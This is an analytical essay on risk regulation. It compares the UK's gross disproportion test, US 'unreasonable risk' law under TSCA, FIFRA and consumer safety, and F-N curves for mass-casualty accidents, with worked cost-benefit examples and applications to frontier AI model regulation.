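cost ÷ safety benefit > disproportion factor

The benefit is the harm prevented, converted into money using official values for deaths and injuries, plus the avoided costs to others, such as those of evacuations and bans on local food. Anything the company saves is subtracted from the cost. If a £3 million valve would save £1 million in plant repairs, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for the hazardous industries, would put the cost at £2 million.

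HSE has only rules of thumb for the size of the factor. Its nuclear inspectors started from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, a factor of 2 for low risks to the public, and a factor of 10 for high risks to the public, all taken from HSE's submission to the Sizewell B inquiry. Its hazardous-industries inspectors adopted similar figures.

HSE's published checklist includes a worked example of a chemical plant with a 1-in-100,000 chance of exploding each year. An explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The plant will run for 25 years, so its lifetime chance of exploding is about 1 in 4,000. Multiplying that chance by the number of casualties and by the money values HSE was using for them in the early 2000s gives the benefit of removing the risk completely.

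| Outcome | People | Value of preventing one case | Lifetime benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684.00 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072.00 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512.50 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15.00 |
| Total | 360 | | £9,283.50 |

HSE rounds the figure down to £9,283. It thinks a disproportion factor above 10 is unlikely here, so the plant might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk of an explosion. A company that wanted to use a smaller factor would have to justify it.

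The arithmetic is right, but the example leaves out discounting, which gives later benefits less weight. HSE's guidance suggests an effective rate of 1.5% a year for health and safety benefits. At that rate the total falls to about £7,700 and the spending limit to £77,000. Discounting changes the limit much less than the other two inputs do. Without discounting, a disproportion factor of 2 instead of 10 would cut the limit to under £19,000, and an explosion ten times as likely would raise it to £930,000.

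The same figures cast doubt on HSE's "obvious" case of the explosion that could kill 150 people. If we assume the chemical plant's probability and lifetime, preventing the deaths is worth about £50,000. With a factor of 10, the company would have to spend at most £500,000, so a £1 million safeguard would be grossly disproportionate unless injuries and other losses doubled the benefit. People seem to think £1 million is a bargain because they picture the explosion and forget to ask how likely it is.

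### Why the comparison favors safety

HSE describes the process as adopting safeguards unless their cost rules them out, which differs from balancing costs against benefits. A strict economist will object that this wastes money. If a plant spends £93,000 for a benefit worth £9,283, the extra £84,000 could have bought more safety elsewhere.

One reply is that the company usually supplies the estimates, and has reasons to overstate its costs and understate the risk. A factor of 10 still gives the right answer if the company has understated the benefit up to tenfold. It gives the wrong answer when the estimates are accurate, so how useful the factor is depends on how far one trusts the figures. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* uses similar reasoning when it tells companies to err on the side of safety.

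The other reply builds on Wright's point about fairness. If the company keeps the savings and others bear the risk, the company should arguably give up more than a pound to spare them a pound's worth of harm. That supports a factor above 1, though it's hard to see how it could help in choosing between 3 and 10.

The choice of factor can determine whether an AI safeguard is required. In the earlier cyberattack example, the last item, human review of suspicious sessions, cost $2.5 million and prevented $0.5 million of expected harm, so Hand's formula did not require it. The 1974 Act protects people, but if the British test extended to property damage, the review would be compulsory with a factor of 10 and optional with a factor of 3, because it cost 5 times the expected harm it prevented.

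By contrast, the test would not require the three-month delay in the biological example. The delay cost $200 million and prevented one expected death. At $10 million per death prevented, the cost was 20 times the benefit, so the developer could release the model without waiting even under a factor of 10.

### An unsettled number

A factor of 30 would make it wait, and a factor that high has some precedent. In slides for pipeline engineers, UKOPA (2006) says the factor is "rarely" above about 30. Fingleton describes a factor in nuclear practice that runs from 10 at the upper safety limit to 1 at the lower target. HSE admits that it has no algorithm for deciding when a disproportion is gross, and that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to consider. Nobody seems to have derived any of these numbers from a principle. They are regulators' and engineers' judgments about how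 much caution Asquith's word "gross" calls for.

Breaching the general duties of the 1974 Act is a crime, even if nobody gets hurt, so this matters more than it would if the penalty were only damages. No statute sets the factor, so a company that honestly chooses a factor of 3 where a court would have chosen 10 may have committed an offence.

Opponents have attacked the phrase "reasonably practicable" both as too lenient and as too strict. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (2007), the European Commission argued that it let employers off too easily, because a European directive made them responsible for workers' safety regardless of cost. The European Court of Justice dismissed the case, finding that the Commission had not shown that the directive required liability without fault, or that the British wording fell short of the directive. The judgment did not clarify how much disproportion counts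 as gross.

Four years later, the UK Supreme Court cast doubt on whether the disproportion has to be gross. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), workers from knitting factories in the English Midlands sued over damage to their hearing. The noise had generally stayed below 90 decibels, the limit in the official code of practice at the time, and the court ruled for the employers by three votes to two. Lord Mance, in the majority, described gross disproportion as "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". Fingleton reports that lawyers disagree about whether this remark is binding. Baker was a civil case, but the same words define the criminal duty, so prosecutors and companies face the same uncertainty.

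### The attack from the nuclear industry

The most serious recent challenge to the test came in November 2025 from the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the British government set up under the economist John Fingleton to make nuclear projects faster and cheaper. Fingleton argues that ALARP has come to require ever lower risks, even when the benefits of reducing them further are negligible.

The taskforce's clearest evidence is a radiation target. HSE treats a 1-in-a-million annual risk of death as broadly acceptable. The standard model of radiation harm assumes that the risk of fatal cancer is proportional to dose, at 5% per sievert. Dividing the acceptable risk by 5% gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts, a year, which is ONR's target for people living near a plant. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year from all sources, mostly nature and medicine,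 and one transatlantic flight delivers four times the annual target. ONR's guidance describes such targets as reflecting "modern standards and expectations", and companies design plants to meet them. Defenders reply that inspectors use the target only to decide when to stop asking for more. The taskforce and the defenders may both be right, since an engineer who wants a quick approval will design to the level at which inspectors stop asking.

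Standards of good practice can also ratchet upward. When Hitachi-GE submitted its boiling water reactor for British approval, some inspectors objected to how high it would lift spent fuel. They cited a 30-centimeter limit at Sizewell B, a reactor of a fundamentally different design. One alternative involved a ramp requiring a 230-meter structure. ONR accepted the original design after much delay and expense. Hitachi-GE also added expensive air filters, which reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

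These examples don't show that the gross disproportion test is too strict. The test wouldn't require a filter with almost no benefit even with a factor of 10, and probably not with a factor of 1,000. Fingleton has a better explanation: hardly anyone in the industry does the calculation. Most of its ALARP arguments are qualitative, and companies expect an extra safeguard to cost them less than arguing with the regulator. The Atomic Weapons Establishment did argue, and saved about £94 million and nine months by pressing for proportionate earthquake controls on a new building. HSE has long listed it as a fallacy that ALARP means continually raising standards or adopting every possible safeguard.

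The taskforce nevertheless wanted to replace "grossly disproportionate" with "proportionate". The new test would consider the hazard, its likelihood, the number of people at risk, the cost and difficulty of the safeguard, and whether the safeguard might prevent "a desirable activity". Adding that last factor would change the test more than dropping "grossly" would, because ALARP compares a safeguard's cost with its safety benefit and has no explicit place for the activity's benefits to everyone else. The taskforce points out that one reactor at Hinkley Point C could avoid 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year, a benefit regulators cannot count in individual decisions. Perry raised the same objection about the patients waiting for the bus.

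### What the government did

*Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government's March response, promised to define the test in legislation by the end of the year, after consulting industry and unions. It isn't clear how much the government intends to concede. The main text promises a definition of "grossly disproportionate", while the implementation plan refers to defining "proportionality" and says protection must not fall. The government also promised an expert panel, due to report by June on how the nuclear sector should apply the three bands. The panel would not reopen HSE's figures, the legal dose limits or the radiation model.

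The work then fell behind schedule. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations, with clarifications of risk definitions more than 90 days late. *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026) reports that in late November the government still aimed to finish the whole overhaul by the end of 2027.

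ONR has moved faster within its own powers. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that ONR has revised its guidance on safety cases, the structured arguments that a plant is acceptably safe, to help companies make them clearer and more proportionate. ONR consulted on its assessment principles over the summer and expected to publish the final version in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). In a policy of 30 September, which Wangmo's page also covers, ONR emphasized that relevant good practice is a regulator's concept, not a legal requirement, and that inspectors may draw on practice from outside the nuclear industry.

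Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the reform rests on assumption rather than evidence and downplays safety risks. They also object that the government never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. Without that comparison, it is hard to count the benefits of a "desirable activity", because they depend on the alternative. A reactor that avoids 4.8 million tonnes of carbon compared with burning gas may avoid much less compared with a wind farm.

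Lawyers expect real consequences. *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, from 39 Essex Chambers, says that risks which would now stop a license application may become acceptable. In *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, Nail (2025) expects important effects well beyond nuclear power, since the 1974 Act also covers other industries.

nuclear-news' *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor’s call* (2026) reports that in November 2026 ONR and the industry's chief executives sent the Chancellor a joint reply on excessive risk aversion, the first time regulators and industry had answered collectively. The taskforce had complained of too little constructive tension between the two sides, and a joint letter is poorly suited to restoring it.

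### When good practice is a year old

HSE's method works best where an industry has made the same thing for decades. Frontier AI developers have no such history, and under SB 53 each writes its own standards. By HSE's reasoning, a safeguard that two leading developers had adopted voluntarily would not yet be good practice, and either could drop it. Someone would first have to evaluate it and get wide agreement, and the models might have changed by then. The noise limit in *Baker* shows the harm that can occur when standards are slow to change. Employers who had followed an official code won their case even though their workers had gone deaf.

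The test would be easier to apply to existing AI models than to old nuclear plants. HSE accepts that bringing an old plant up to modern standards may cost too much, because it means rebuilding physical structures. A developer can add a new filter to a model on its own servers fairly cheaply, so it could rarely make that argument. Once it has released the weights, it can't add the filter to other people's copies, so it has to compare cost and risk before release.

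The taskforce's complaint about ratchets, that standards rise with "no clear link to an increase in risk", is also somewhat weaker for AI. A model that can find software flaws its predecessor couldn't is a greater hazard, and last year's safeguards may not be enough for it. HSE would tighten its demands in that case, and relax them if evidence showed that a hazard was smaller than people had thought.

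With little good practice to rely on, a regulator would need the calculation much more often, and its result is only as reliable as the probabilities used. HSE expects a company that wants to omit a safeguard to test how far its answer depends on uncertain inputs. For the human review of suspicious sessions, the ratio of cost to benefit was 5. If an attack is ten times more likely than the developer thinks, the ratio falls to 0.5 and any version of the test requires the review. The ratio rises to 50 if an attack is ten times less likely, and no disproportion factor in ordinary use would then require the review. Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe can differ by much more than a factor of ten.

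A developer with figures like these could not show gross disproportion, so under the British presumption it would have to pay for the review. That seems sensible for a $2.5 million safeguard. But keeping the model unreleased for another three months is also a safeguard, as is each further delay. If nobody can estimate the risk well enough to show that the burden of waiting is grossly disproportionate to it, the presumption sets no point at which the developer may stop waiting.

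## How American agencies decide that a risk is unreasonable

SB 1047's sponsors explained "unreasonable risk" by pointing to accident law, but federal regulators use the phrase too. Since the 1970s, agencies have had to find that a pesticide, household product or industrial chemical poses an unreasonable risk before restricting it, and companies have challenged many of those findings in court. Congress has written two kinds of these laws. Under a *balancing* law, the agency considers the cost of a restriction and the product's benefits when deciding whether the risk is unreasonable. Under a *risk-only* law, the agency must first decide whether the risk is unreasonable without looking at cost, and then considers cost when choosing a remedy.

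### The arithmetic behind a federal rule

Agencies estimate costs and benefits under both kinds of law. For rules with an effect of $100 million a year or more, they follow Circular A-4, a manual from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office.

Suppose a solvent causes 20 fatal cancers a year among the workers who use it. That number is the *baseline*, the harm expected without a new rule. If companies were already switching to something safer, the baseline would be lower and any rule would prevent fewer deaths. The agency then lists its options, which here are compulsory ventilation and a ban. It predicts the effects of each, converts those effects into money and subtracts the cost.

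| Option | Annual cost | Deaths prevented | Value of deaths prevented | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ventilation | $100 million | 12 | $164 million | $64 million |
| Ban | $300 million | 20 | $274 million | −$26 million |

Ventilation wins. Going on to a ban would save eight more lives for another $200 million, or $25 million each.

The table values each death prevented at $13.7 million, the Department of Transportation's *value of a statistical life* for analyses in 2024 dollars. Economists infer such figures mostly from the extra pay people get for dangerous work. If 10,000 workers each accept $1,370 a year for an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the group receives $13.7 million for one expected death. The figure therefore prices small risks to many people, not any particular person's life. It depends on the assumption that the workers knew the risk and could have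 taken other jobs.

The last step is *discounting*, which matters here because cancer usually appears long after exposure. If the deaths come 20 years later, the benefit of ventilation shrinks from $164 million to $111 million at a discount rate of 2% a year, $91 million at 3% and $42 million at 7%. Ventilation costs $100 million, so on the same evidence about the solvent it passes at 2% and fails at 3%.

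Administrations have disagreed about these discount rates. The 2003 Circular A-4 has agencies calculate at 3% and 7%, and Cordes (2026) calls it a durable framework used under six administrations. The Biden administration's revision lowered the main rate to 2% and applied to proposed rules from March 2024, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). In January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to withdraw the revision and restore the 2003 text. OMB had also revised its circular on federal spending to match the Biden version, and Robinson points out in *Guidance Is Not Enough* that it had not rescinded that circular. The Trump administration has also extended White House review to more agencies. The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) requires independent regulators to follow the executive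 order that governs the review.

The analysis seems to influence decisions. Resources' *When Is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, a historical study of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), found that the agency was more likely to choose a standard if it saved more lives and less likely if it cost more. But the result depends on what analysts include. Farber (2026), in *Regulatory Blind Spots*, argues that agencies now repealing rules seem to overlook key benefits of those rules, and make bad decisions as a result. Even when the analysis is good, the law may not allow an agency to act on it. When EPA reviewed 15 of its regulations, it found it had been able to take full account of the analysis in only six.

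### Laws that put cost inside the finding

The federal pesticide law, FIFRA (the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act), has the clearest definition. EPA may not register a pesticide that causes "unreasonable adverse effects", which include any unreasonable risk to people or the environment, "taking into account the economic, social, and environmental costs and benefits" of its use. The risk from a toxic spray can be reasonable while nothing else will save a crop, and become unreasonable once a safer spray is available. In 1996 Congress made an exception for residues in food, for which EPA generally needs a reasonable certainty of no harm. FIFRA therefore now contains both a test that weighs costs and benefits and one that generally does not.

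The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 does not define "unreasonable risk". In *Forester v. CPSC* (1977), a case about bicycles, the federal appeals court in Washington decided that "unreasonable" called for "a balancing test like that familiar in tort law". The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had to weigh the severity and likelihood of injury against the harm its regulation would do to manufacturers and consumers. This is Learned Hand's negligence formula, with the burden of a regulation in place of the burden of a precaution. Congress tightened the test in 1981 by requiring that a rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs and that the rule be the least burdensome one that adequately reduces the risk.

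The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, which covers most industrial chemicals, worked in a similar way. EDF (2015), an environmental advocacy group, explains that EPA had to balance costs and other non-risk factors against the danger before it could call a risk unreasonable. Under the old wording, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 6*, EPA needed only "a reasonable basis to conclude" that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk. But EPA then had to use the least burdensome requirement that gave adequate protection. *TSCA §§6 and 7* lists the economic consequences it had to consider, including those for small business and technological innovation.

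### Two hundred and forty rats

A company can ask a court to overturn a rule made under either the consumer law or TSCA on the ground that the agency lacks *substantial evidence*, meaning evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate given the whole record. The CPSC learned how demanding this standard could be when it banned urea-formaldehyde foam, an insulation that gives off formaldehyde gas. Builders had put the foam into more than 500,000 homes since 1976, and the CPSC had received over 600 complaints about its health effects.

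The ban, issued in April 1982, covered homes and schools. The CPSC put the added risk of cancer for residents at up to 51 in a million. If another 500,000 homes with three people each had installed the foam, that would have meant at most about 77 extra cancers.

A year later the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the ban because it lacked substantial evidence. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Gulf South Insulation v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983) lists the evidence the CPSC had used, including tests in homes and laboratories and investigations of residents' complaints. The court found that the cancer estimate relied on one experiment with 240 rats, which breathed far more formaldehyde than the residents did. With so few animals, 20 more or fewer tumors could have changed the prediction drastically. Many of the homes tested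 belonged to people who had complained, so they were not a fair sample. The CPSC also had not estimated the risk of eye and throat irritation at the formaldehyde levels usual in foam-insulated homes.

The CPSC asked for a rehearing, citing "several significant factual and legal errors", but didn't get the ban back. According to the CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted*, Solicitor General Rex Lee, who decided which cases the government took to the Supreme Court, declined to appeal but wrote that his decision didn't reflect disagreement with the merit of the ban.

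The court was right that a study of 240 rats cannot support a figure as exact as 51 in a million, but the CPSC may not have needed one. A wide range would have been enough if even its lower end justified the cost of the ban, but the CPSC had published a precise estimate and had to defend it. The International Agency for Research on Cancer has since classified formaldehyde as a human carcinogen, which supports the CPSC's view that the gas is dangerous but not its estimate of the risk in those homes. An AI regulator with only one trial of how much a model helps novices in a laboratory would be open to the same criticism, and would be similarly tempted to derive a precise risk estimate from it.

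### Ten years of work on asbestos

EPA began trying to ban asbestos under TSCA in 1979. It drew on more than a hundred studies and in 1989 issued a rule that would have ended most uses in three stages. EPA estimated that the rule would save 202 lives, or 148 if discounted, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit overturned nearly all of the rule, leaving the ban in force only for products that nobody was making or importing any more.

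EPA had compared a ban on asbestos only with no new rule. The court held that the words "least burdensome" required EPA to start with the mildest option, such as warning labels, and work upward, estimating costs and benefits at each step, until it reached an adequate one. The court said EPA should also have examined what people would use instead of asbestos. There was credible evidence that some asbestos-free brakes stopped cars less well, so a ban meant to prevent cancer could have caused fatal crashes.

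The judges also went through EPA's own figures product by product.

| Product | Cost of ban | Lives saved | Cost per life saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pipe | $128–227 million | 3 | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | $23–34 million | 0.32 | $72–106 million |
| Coatings | $46–181 million | 3.33 | $14–54 million |
| Paper products | $4–5 million | 0.60 | $7–8 million |

The court remarked that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than twice as many Americans over the same thirteen years as asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings. EPA replied that it had counted lives saved only up to the year 2000 and that the ban would save more later. The court said that unquantified benefits can decide a close case but cannot produce a "wholesale shift on the balance beam".

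The ban as a whole looked much better than these four products did. It would have cost $2.2 million to $5.4 million per life saved, or roughly $6 million to $14 million in 2024 prices, which is at or below roughly what the Department of Transportation would pay today. Without the four products in the table, it would have cost under $3 million per life in the prices of the time. EPA had made the bundling mistake from the negligence cases, and the court that caught it threw out the good part of the ban along with the bad. For brakes, where most of the remaining lives were at stake, the gap in the record was the safety of the substitutes.

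After 1991, EPA stopped trying to ban existing chemicals, and the case became the standard example of cost-benefit analysis crippling a regulator. Rothschild (2024) disputes parts of that story, citing procedural and political delays in TSCA's early years and OMB's interference with the asbestos rule. The court's reasoning supports some of this skepticism, because EPA could have managed to weigh the costs of one ban against its benefits. It failed at the much larger task of doing so for every milder measure and every substitute.

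### A drink of water and a tank of gasoline

A risk-only law avoids much of that work, but the agency then needs a way to tell which risks are large enough to regulate. The Supreme Court's best-known attempt to answer that question was the 1980 *Benzene* case (*Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*), which concerned a workplace safety law that doesn't contain the words "unreasonable risk".

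The policy of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) was to assume that no level of a carcinogen is safe, and so to set the limit as low as industry could feasibly go. Under this policy, it cut the permitted level of benzene, which causes leukemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. *Assessing Regulatory Costs and Benefits*, a comment on an earlier stage of the case, describes how the Fifth Circuit overturned the new limit. The Supreme Court upheld the Fifth Circuit without a majority opinion. Justice Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, concluded that OSHA had to show a *significant* risk at the existing level before lowering the limit.

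Stevens gave two examples. A one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not a significant risk, but if regularly breathing gasoline vapor with 2% benzene carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and try to reduce it. Agencies and lawyers have quoted this passage ever since, and OSHA came to treat a risk of one in a thousand over a working life as a benchmark.

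The two risks differ by a factor of a million largely because the first is for a single drink and the second is for a habit. Someone who drinks eight glasses a day for 70 years takes about 204,000 drinks, which brings the lifetime risk to about 1 in 4,900, or about a fifth of the risk Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on. Similarly, if each conversation with an AI model had a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to disaster, a billion conversations a day would lead to an average of one disaster a day.

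Stevens wrote that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket." OSHA did not have to be precise, and it could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientific thought supported them. The original rule had failed because OSHA had not calculated the risk. In 1987 OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million again, this time with a calculation. It estimated that about 95 of every 1,000 workers exposed to the old limit for a whole career would die of leukemia, compared with about 10 at the new limit.

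### TSCA without the balancing

Congress rewrote TSCA in 2016, largely because of the asbestos case, and removed the words "least burdensome" from section 6. The current section, in the U.S. Code, requires EPA to determine whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors". If it does, EPA must restrict the chemical enough that it no longer presents that risk.

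EPA considers cost when it chooses among restrictions. It must publish the costs and benefits of its rule and of at least one main alternative, and take them into account as far as practicable. Before it prevents a particular use, it must also consider whether a feasible and safer substitute will be available. But EPA may not choose a cheap restriction that leaves the unreasonable risk in place. It can grant a time-limited exemption for critical uses with no safer substitute. U.S. Code section 2604 applies the same risk-only test to new chemicals before they go on sale.

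Congress still did not define "unreasonable", so EPA has to draw the line. For cancer among workers, it generally starts from a lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000. For most other illnesses it uses a *margin of exposure*:

margin = lowest dose known to cause harm ÷ dose people actually receive

EPA compares this margin with a benchmark, often 10 or more, that allows for people more sensitive than those studied and for gaps in the data.

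A lawsuit over fluoride in drinking water illustrates the method. TSCA lets citizens ask a judge to find a risk unreasonable if EPA refuses to act. In 2024, a federal judge in California took 4 milligrams per liter as a level at which fluoride harms children's intelligence. American cities aim for 0.7, which is lower by a factor of 5.7. Because that margin was below the benchmark of 10, the judge found the risk unreasonable. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell reports that the Ninth Circuit vacated the decision in May 2026 and sent the case back. EPA's appeal had raised legal objections rather than disputing the judge's science.

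The benchmark decided the fluoride case at trial, because with a benchmark of 5 the same evidence would not have shown an unreasonable risk. Scientists can say something about how much people differ in sensitivity, but how much extra margin to allow for the unknown is a choice about how cautious to be. EPA's old review of its 15 regulations had already found that criteria such as "health effects thresholds" often do not draw clear distinctions. A risk-only law removes cost from the finding, but a good deal of policy still enters through technical-looking numbers such as the benchmark.

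### Methylene chloride

The hardest test of the new TSCA came in September 2026, again at the Fifth Circuit, in a case about methylene chloride. This solvent, used in paint strippers, can kill quickly in a closed room and may cause cancer. According to *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026), EPA evaluated 53 uses of it in 2020, under the first Trump administration, and found an unreasonable risk to health in 47. The Biden administration replaced those separate findings with a single finding for the whole chemical. In 2024 it banned 40 of the uses and put strict controls on the other 13.

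In *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, the court vacated both the rule and the finding behind it, for reasons set out in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026). The judges held that EPA must make its finding use by use. They rejected its assumption that workers wear no protective equipment, which EPA had not backed with evidence and which conflicted with OSHA's standards. They also questioned whether EPA had shown a need for its exposure limit of 2 parts per million over eight hours, when OSHA's is 25. The court denied a petition for stricter rules from the Sierra Club, an environmental group.

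The use-by-use requirement by itself might be easy for EPA to meet, since the agency had already judged the risks of 47 uses unreasonable, one use at a time. But the court also found fault with the risk assessment. Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, emphasizes that EPA now needs a strong justification for discounting anything in its record. In *Court’s methylene chloride decision leaves public health in danger*, written for the campaign group Toxic-Free Future, Hitchcock (2026) complains that the ruling makes EPA start over after 12 years.

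Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025) reports that EPA had already told the court in May 2025 that it would no longer defend two of its positions. That September, EPA proposed returning to separate findings for each use in all risk evaluations and taking protective equipment into account.

In May 2026, by contrast, the Ninth Circuit sent back a TSCA rule on decaBDE, a flame retardant, because it covered too little. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend*, EPA had failed to deal adequately with exposure from waste and sewage. In August, a group of states filed a brief defending the whole-chemical approach in a case about another solvent, trichloroethylene (California Attorney General, 2026).

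Asbestos is the best evidence that the 2016 design made a difference. In March 2024 EPA banned chrysotile, the only kind still imported, and gave chlorine manufacturers at least five years to convert their plants. The benefits EPA could express in money were far smaller than the costs, and under the old law that would probably have defeated the ban. Industry challenged the ban in the Fifth Circuit, where *East Fork* is now a precedent. EPA announced in June 2025 that it would reconsider the ban, then dropped the plan within weeks.

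### What an AI regulator would have to prove

A heavy burden of proof seems to hinder regulators more than a duty to consider cost. The foam, asbestos and methylene chloride rulings all came from one court with a demanding view of evidence, and the methylene chloride ruling came under a risk-only law. EPA has regulated pesticides under FIFRA's balancing test for half a century, helped by the requirement that manufacturers make the case for their products. Balancing does add to what an agency must prove, especially when the law also demands the least burdensome remedy.

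For a frontier model, that addition could be enormous. To stop a release under a law like the original TSCA, a regulator would have to show that it would not be enough to improve the filters, limit access to vetted users, or delay the release by one month instead of three. Each comparison would need its own estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, and even one such estimate is hard to defend. The regulator would also have to consider what users would do instead. If they moved to a rival's model with weaker safeguards, blocking the first model might increase the danger, as switching to worse brakes might have done.

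Balancing makes the regulator state what the public would lose if a model were restricted, an advantage that the invented developer's critics should take seriously. An agency that may not mention a model's benefits when it judges the risk can still be influenced by them, most easily by accepting a risk that it would condemn in a less useful product. Nobody outside the agency could then tell how much weight it gave the benefits. The balancing in the House's FRONTIER Act would at least make that judgment public.

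*East Fork* suggests two further problems for a risk-only AI law. First, EPA could list 53 uses of a solvent, but nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model. If a court insisted on a separate finding for each use, the regulator might never finish. The ban on release in SB 1047 would have needed a finding about the model as a whole. Second, the dispute over protective equipment would recur as a dispute over filters. A regulator that tested a model without its safeguards would be making the same kind of assumption as EPA, which assumed that workers wear no protective equipment, while a developer that tested it only with them would be assuming that they always work. *East Fork* would require evidence of how well the safeguards work in practice, which for AI means trying to break them.

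TSCA's timetable would also be too slow for AI. EPA has up to three years to evaluate a chemical and two more to issue a rule, plus extensions of up to two years. By then a model would be several generations out of date, but if the developer had published its weights, they would still be in circulation.

Congress could relieve some of the pressure by writing "may present" instead of "presents". EPA must find that a chemical *presents* an unreasonable risk before it regulates an existing use. The law on hazardous waste sites covers substances that *may* present a substantial danger, and in August 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington read "may" as permission to act without certainty. The risk still has to be "serious and real, not hypothesized", according to Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS*. That phrase is more promising for AI than "imminent",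 but a developer and a regulator could still argue over whether the risk of an engineered pandemic, which has never happened, is real or hypothesized.

Even a regulator that won that argument would need a threshold for unreasonable risk, and the ones agencies have set under these laws don't suit AI models. One in a thousand and one in ten thousand are risks to a single worker who breathes the same air for years. Like HSE's bands, they don't help a regulator judge a model that might kill 20,000 people at once.

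## Numerical limits on accidents that kill many people

Regulators of nuclear sites and chemical works limit how often an accident may kill a given number of people. In principle, a company that exceeds the limit can't justify this by arguing that a safeguard costs too much or that its product is useful. Limits on the risk to one person work the same way and are more common.

### The risk to one person

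Britain's limits on individual risk are the upper edges of the bands that HSE uses with the gross disproportion test. For nuclear accidents, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, applies the stricter public limit of 1 in 10,000 a year to workers as well. HSE admits that its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, British farming and forestry killed about 1 worker in 13,000, when the limit for workers was 1 in 1,000.

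The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expresses its limits as a share of other risks. Under its 1986 safety goals, a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. *Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on managing the risks of advanced AI, notes in a footnote that this does not mean a 0.1% chance of a fatal accident. If other accidents kill 1 American in 2,000 each year, the accident goal limits each resident's risk of dying in a reactor accident to 1 in 2 million per year. The goal would loosen if more Americans died in car crashes.

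None of these limits depends on how many people live near the plant. If each neighbor's risk is the same, a plant with 100 neighbors and a plant with 100,000 get the same result, even though an accident at the second could kill a thousand times as many people.

### Reading an F-N curve

Regulators use an *F-N curve* to limit large accidents. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people. Both axes rise in factors of ten. An engineer draws a site's curve by listing its possible accidents and adding up their frequencies, starting with the deadliest. The following example uses invented figures for a chemical works with three possible accidents.

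| Deaths | Yearly chance of this accident | Yearly chance of this many deaths or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 60 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 9,100 |
| 5 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 900 |

The last column gives the points on the curve. The regulator draws its limit on the same axes, usually as a straight line, and the works fails if any part of its curve is above the limit.

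The slope of the line determines how much rarer a larger accident has to be. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare if the slope is −1, and a hundred times as rare if it is −2. With a slope of −1, deaths multiplied by frequency is the same at every point on the line, so 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year and 1,000 deaths at 1 in 100,000 a year both come to one expected death per century.

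The Netherlands uses the steeper slope. For accidents at hazardous plants that kill ten or more people, its guideline is

F ≤ 1 ÷ (1,000 × N²)

The Dutch limit allows a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million for one that kills 100, and 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000. Local authorities may allow a higher risk if they give reasons. The hypothetical chemical works' risk of an accident that kills 400 people is 1,600 times the Dutch limit.

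A steep slope gives large accidents more weight than their death tolls alone would. This can be reasonable, since a disaster that kills 1,000 people at once can overwhelm hospitals and leave a town unable to recover. But it also means that a regulator will work harder to prevent a death in a large accident than a death in a small one, and it isn't obvious how to explain that to the families of people who die in small accidents.

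### Fifty deaths and Canvey Island

The best-known British figure for large accidents comes from HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which proposes that an accident causing "the death of 50 people or more in a single event" is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The invented works would pass because its chance of killing 50 or more people is about 1 in 9,100 a year.

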